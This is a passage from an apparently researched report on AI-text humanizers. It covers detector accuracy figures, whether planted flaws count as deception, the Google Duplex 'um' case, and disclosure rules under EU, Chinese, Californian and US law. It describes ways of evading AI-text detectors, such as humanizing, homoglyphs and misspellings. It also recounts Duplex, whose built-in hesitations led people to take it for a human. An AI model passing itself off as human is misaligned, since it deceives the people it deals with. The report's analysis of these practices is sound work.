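| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 8% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 | 5% | 8% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.44 | 0.66 | 4% | 20% |

Humanizing made the text harder for Jev to recognise but easier for Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and the RoBERTa classifier. A buyer who chose a humanizer for its score on one detector could therefore do worse on another. Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect when they paraphrased text without using a detector to guide them.

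However, the AI versions were unusual because Wang, Zhu and Chen had told models to rewrite the human passages in an exaggerated AI style, with long, even sentences and plenty of words such as "Furthermore". On the 38 passages rewritten by models from 2026, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39, so they tended to rate this stereotypical AI prose as more human than the originals. The cause is unknown, but formatting is ruled out because removing the line breaks lowered both figures further.

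Jev's advantage may not extend to the commercial humanizers. In a pilot test with 30 texts, including some from the October benchmark, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.84, Binoculars 0.80 and Jev 0.78. The main comparison covered only one kind of prose and one open humanizer, and included no commercial detector.

Jev also wrongly flags too much human writing at its normal threshold. When it flagged every text it rated as more likely AI than human, it caught 80% of the humanized passages but also flagged 24% of the human originals. If these rates held for 1,000 essays, of which 100 were AI-written and humanized and the rest were written by people, Jev would correctly flag 80 essays and wrongly flag 216. The true rate of false flags could be lower, because some of the government passages date from 2026 and may have been written with AI help.

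## Deception, disclosure and the law

A student who plants a misspelling in an AI-written essay may deceive the teacher without lying, because a misspelling isn't a statement.

### False statements and false impressions

Philosophers usually define lying more narrowly than deception. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false in order to get the listener to believe it. A person deceives someone by intentionally causing them to believe something that is false and that the deceiver believes to be false.

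Deception doesn't require a statement. A person can deceive by packing a bag to suggest a holiday, wearing a police uniform or telling the truth in a fake accent. A deliberate flaw in AI-written text is much like the fake accent, since the words may all be true while the manner gives a false idea of who is speaking. This answers the defence that style is not testimony, because a writer's spelling can mislead even though it isn't a statement.

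Deception, unlike lying, requires that someone be fooled. A misspelling added to an AI-written essay doesn't deceive a teacher who never notices it, although handing in the essay may. Some philosophers also count it as deception to help someone keep a false belief they already hold. This applies to the classroom because most teachers start by assuming that a student wrote the essay, and a misspelling may stop them from changing their minds.

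A student who adds homoglyphs to a text can deceive a teacher who relies on a detector's report, even though the text looks normal to the teacher. The detector presumably has no beliefs, so strictly speaking nobody can deceive it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of lying to people through a machine, in which someone enters false answers at a cash machine.

Whether an edit is deceptive also depends on the writer's purpose. Cutting a stock phrase is usually ordinary editing, but it may be part of a deception if the writer does it only because a teacher treats the phrase as a sign of AI.

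### A banned chatbot and a false accusation

Suppose a student whose course bans AI has a chatbot write an essay, then adds two misspellings to make the teacher believe the student wrote it. If the teacher believes it, the student has clearly deceived them. The student would also be lying if they signed a declaration that the work was their own, or if they added an invented memory of reading in the library after school.

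Many people think that misleading someone is less bad than lying to them. Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul have criticised this view, and Holger Baumann argues against their criticism in a 2015 article listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of: The Definition of Lying and Deception*. The dispute makes little difference to a student who submits disguised AI text, because the student gets the same unearned grade by lying or by misleading.

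Suppose another student writes an essay without AI, a detector flags it, and the student humanizes it before resubmitting it. This student wants the teacher to believe the truth, that the student did the work. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* reports that some students who say they never use AI run their work through humanizers as a precaution.

An innocent student who uses a humanizer may still deceive the teacher in a smaller way. If the humanizer uses a language model, the model has written some of the sentences, and a teacher who thinks no AI touched the essay is wrong. Under a complete ban on AI, the student would have broken the rule while trying to avoid a false accusation. Adding misspellings by hand avoids this problem. The teacher might misjudge the student's spelling but would be right about who wrote the essay.

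Students who fear being falsely accused of using AI have a good excuse for adding flaws to their own writing. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) describes news reports of falsely accused students who had to prove their innocence. Some had their grades withheld or failed subjects. *Writing Worse to Pass* (2026), a conference paper, examines students' Reddit discussions about how to show that they are human. Pal reports in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (2026) that professional writers face the same pressure.

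The excuse doesn't make humanizing a good defence, because it can backfire. The original version history would usually be better evidence.

### Ghostwriting and marketing

Defenders of hidden AI help can point out that people have long accepted ghostwriting. Politicians read speeches by paid writers, and few listeners feel cheated. If a company can pay a copywriter to describe its boots, using a model instead seems no more dishonest.

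This argument seems right for an ordinary product page. Readers probably have no particular belief about who wrote the description, so an uneven rhythm doesn't mislead them in a way that matters. They need the price and the materials to be correct.

Ghostwriting is acceptable mainly where the audience expects it. A student may not hire a ghostwriter for an exam essay, and medical editors condemn undisclosed ghostwriting in journals. The comparison between AI writing and ghostwriting also fails when flaws are added to hide the ghostwriter. Suppose a company adds typing errors to its founder's newsletter so that subscribers think she wrote it herself. The errors serve their purpose only if some subscribers would care that she didn't write it.

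Customer reviews are a simpler case. If a model writes "I wore these boots all winter", the company that posts the review is making a false statement. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones.

### Google Duplex and the spoken "um"

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of an AI system called Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant. The system said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered didn't seem to realise they were talking to a machine. Critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, objected that Google had built a system that deceived people. Within days the company promised that Duplex would identify itself. In a demonstration for journalists that June, it introduced itself as Google's automated booking service.

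Google's engineers had explained in a blog post that hesitations such as "hmm" and "uh" made the speech more natural and signalled that the system was still processing. People use "um" in much the same way, to show that they haven't finished speaking.

An "um" is not a statement, so it can't be a lie, but it can still deceive, depending on what the listener believes and what the designers intended. Google might have said at first that any confusion was accidental, but that is hard for a company to keep saying once it knows people are mistaking its system for a person. Disclosure is a good remedy because it corrects the false belief and still lets the system use "um" to fill a pause.

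The practical reason is weaker for a chatbot that types. A reader doesn't need an "um" to know that an answer is coming, and a program that delays a finished answer to seem thoughtful misleads the reader about what it is doing. Disclosure may not entirely remove the effect of human-like flaws, since Bluvstein and colleagues found that corrected typos made an agent seem more human even to people who knew it was a chatbot.

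### What readers lose

Some readers have a much stronger claim than others to know how a text was written. Someone checking a shop's opening hours only needs them to be correct, but a teacher needs to know what the student can do.

Giray argues that humanizers damage scientific writing by separating writing from thinking, producing text that sounds scholarly but has no real understanding behind it. This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to an AI draft that nobody has humanized. The humanizer itself removes signs that might have made a reviewer check the draft more carefully. Giray also expects users to become worse at judging information and to fill university archives with text that involved no real inquiry. Testing those predictions would require following the same writers for several years.

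Hidden AI use also makes honest work weaker evidence of ability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Fakery* (Pickus and Niebuhr, 2025) compares classroom integrity to a currency, which works only while people trust it. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) makes a similar point about degrees. If employers stop believing that a degree shows what a graduate can do, the students who worked honestly lose the most. One disguised essay does little of this harm by itself.

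But some of these signals were unfair to begin with. Polished English partly reflects whether a writer grew up speaking it. Misha Teplitskiy thinks humanizers help non-native speakers compete by making AI-polished English sound more natural, according to Li Huiyu (2026) in *“人性化”工具可消除AI生成文本的痕迹，引发科学家警惕*, a Chinese report on Nature's story about Academic Humanizer.

This is a good argument for polishing. It supports humanizing only to the extent that readers or detectors penalise prose that sounds like AI, and it doesn't support planting errors, which undoes some of the polish. It also doesn't apply to a scientist who has a model write the paper and then hides the fact.

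Miguel Angel Blazquez Rodriguez, a plant biologist in Valencia, called the use of Academic Humanizer deceptive. Its developer, Jie Ding, replied that the tool should be judged separately from what people do with it, and that failing to disclose AI help where the rules require it is misconduct however the text was produced. But Ding's own intentions also matter, and the tool's page originally promised to remove signs of AI. After the criticism, Ding added a note that the tool doesn't release authors from any duty to disclose.

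### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them for anything other than private, non-professional purposes. The table shows the main duties that concern text.

| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot or phone agent | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
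| Provider of a system that generates text | Mark the output in a form that software can detect | Standard editing; output that doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning |
| Deployer who publishes AI text to inform people about matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered the text | Text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility |

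A Duplex call in the EU would now require disclosure, but a newspaper could publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor had reviewed it and the paper took responsibility for it. A student's essay normally isn't published to inform the public, so the labeling duty doesn't apply.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output.

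The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these duties, and a Commission press release gives spelling and grammar correction as examples of standard editing. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists further text that providers don't have to mark, including captions, source code and translations. Providers may mark such text anyway, as Anthropic does with Claude's translations.

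On 10 June, the European Commission also published a code of practice on how to comply. The Commission describes it as voluntary in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

In an interview summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, said that watermarking harms the quality only of very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Many emails and product descriptions are shorter than that.

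### Does Article 50 bind humanizer sellers?

A humanizer built on a language model generates text, so its seller appears to have the same duty to mark output as the maker of a chatbot. The Act applies to providers who put systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This duty would conflict with a company's promise that no software can recognise its text as AI-written.

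A seller might claim the exception for output that doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning. Most humanizers are advertised as preserving meaning, but they also replace much of the wording, and in their audit, Wang, Zhu and Chen found that all 11 products they tested sometimes changed facts. A seller's claim to the exception therefore looks weak for a thorough rewrite, though no court or regulator seems to have ruled on it. A simple program that swaps letters from a fixed table probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

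The maximum fine for failing to mark output is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a humanizer start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000.

The marking duty applies to providers, and its wording does not forbid users from removing the mark. A student who removes a watermark by paraphrasing the text may violate the university's rules but not this duty.

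### China, California and US consumer law

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a visible notice on generated text and a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who publish AI-generated content online must declare it. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, or to provide tools or services for doing so.

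A website that advertised label removal would clearly risk violating that ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers an ordinary humanizer, because someone who copies only the body of a text has already left out the notice and the metadata. Users can also get text without a visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

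California's bot-disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. A sales chatbot that fakes hesitation could break this law if its operator meant to deceive customers in this way, but the law does not cover an AI-written essay or email that a person sends. It apparently does not cover phone calls like Duplex's either, because it applies only to online communication. California's later AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio but not text.

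The US has no general federal requirement to label AI text, but the FTC can act against companies that make deceptive claims. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, testing showed the detector was only 53% accurate on general text. The final order, approved that August, bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

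The same principle should apply to a humanizer seller who promises undetectable text without evidence, although the FTC doesn't seem to have brought such a case. Holding a seller responsible for its customers' deception is harder. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews, but the agency set the order aside in December 2025. For now, a humanizer seller in the US may face more legal risk from making false claims about its product than from what customers do with it.

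### Journal and university rules

Journals and universities can punish conduct that no labelling law covers. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes several 2023 and 2024 policies for authors.

| Organisation | What authors had to disclose |
|---|---|
| Nature Portfolio | Nothing, if AI only copy-edited human-written text |
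| Science | Any AI help with writing, in the cover letter and acknowledgements |
| International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) | Writing assistance, in the cover letter and acknowledgements |
| Committee on Publication Ethics | Which tool the authors used and how |
| World Association of Medical Journal Editors | The type and extent of use, and every prompt that generated new text |

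None of the quoted passages mentions humanizers, but most would cover them. Under Nature's policy, a scientist could probably humanize the wording of a paper they wrote themselves without declaring it. The exception covers only improvements to human-written text, so it would not apply to humanizing an AI draft. Somebody who used a humanizer website would find the last policy in the table hard to follow, because such sites may not show customers the instructions they give the model.

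The ICMJE's 2026 recommendations also warn about confidentiality, according to Shimabukuro (2026). A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a humanizer could breach confidentiality even if the finished review is honest.

Research funders can be stricter than journals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) forbids grant applications substantially written by AI. Li Huiyu mentions a researcher who used AI to apply for 40 grants at once. Michael Lauer, who used to oversee the NIH's external grants, said that using a humanizer to evade detection would be very serious misconduct, and that a cover-up is worse than the original violation.

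University rules that name humanizers are hard to find. Epaphras and Mtenzi (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of AI Text Humanising Tools in Reducing AI Detection*, call on academic institutions to adopt policies on humanizers. A ban on undisclosed AI writing would cover a humanized AI essay. But a specific rule could help honest students who humanize their own essays for fear of being falsely flagged, and who may not realize this counts as using AI.

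Enforcing the rules is a bigger problem than wording them. Goldbach reports that Indiana University's Kelley School of Business doesn't approve detectors because they are too unreliable. England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, a charity, published research in November 2026 based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It found that students could often use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect. Goldbach, who sells software that tracks the writing process, recommends assessing drafts as well as the final essay and argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake them. That is true of a paraphrasing tool alone, but autotypers already imitate part of a drafting history.

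### The case against compulsory disclosure

Hosseini and colleagues used to support compulsory disclosure of AI writing help. They now think it should be voluntary when a model only improves the grammar, style or readability of existing text. They still distinguish this from having a model write new sentences, which may repeat other people's work without credit. Their paper responds to three arguments for disclosure:

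- **Credit.** Disclosure stops researchers from taking credit for a machine's work. Hosseini and colleagues reply that nobody credits a spelling checker or a word processor, and that AI editing is becoming just as ordinary.
- **Evaluation.** Disclosure tells readers which passages to treat with caution. In practice, authors write a general sentence saying that ChatGPT improved the readability, which doesn't identify any passage.
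- **Editorial policy.** Disclosure lets editors check that a paper follows the journal's rules. But Hosseini and colleagues know of no journal that bans AI writing assistance, so there is no ban for editors to enforce.

Their weakest argument is that journals can't enforce compulsory disclosure because nobody can always detect AI text. Journals already rely on authors' honesty about many things that editors can't check, and a rule still guides honest authors. If evasion were a good reason to drop a rule, the case for dropping it would get stronger as humanizers improved.

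The distinction between editing and writing is also less clear than they suggest when they say that a model asked to improve grammar and style will do only that. In the peer-review study by Saha, Juneja and colleagues, chatbots with loose instructions sometimes added new points to the reviews they polished. An author might sincerely report only editing help and still submit claims that came from the model.

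Their concern about bias is more persuasive. If a disclosure suggests that an author isn't a native English speaker, editors and reviewers may judge the paper more harshly. Hosseini and colleagues therefore propose optional checkboxes for different kinds of AI help, which readers would see only after publication. A journal could also make the checkboxes compulsory, which would protect authors from bias during review while keeping disclosure.

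### How disclosure affects trust

Disclosure can damage trust, which gives even well-meaning writers a reason to hide AI use. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants consistently trusted those who disclosed their AI use less than those who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Rewording the disclosure didn't remove the effect.

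The University of Michigan research on AI-written messages suggests the same. In Uuk's newsletter, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge mentions evidence that engagement with media falls significantly once people know AI generated it, though the newsletter gives no figures.

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the writer disclosed it. Even a selfish writer can therefore be better off disclosing, depending on the risk of exposure. For example, if disclosure lowered trust by 10 points and exposure lowered it by 20, hiding AI use would lose less trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below 50%.

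If the chance of being caught is 60%, writers who hide their AI use lose an average of 12 points, and disclosure is the better choice. A humanizer that lowers the chance to 20% reduces the average loss to 4 points, so hiding becomes more attractive. Better detection could raise that loss again. Journals and teachers could also reduce the loss from disclosure, for example by not penalising permitted help. If writers lost only 3 points by disclosing, disclosure would be the better choice even for those with a humanizer.
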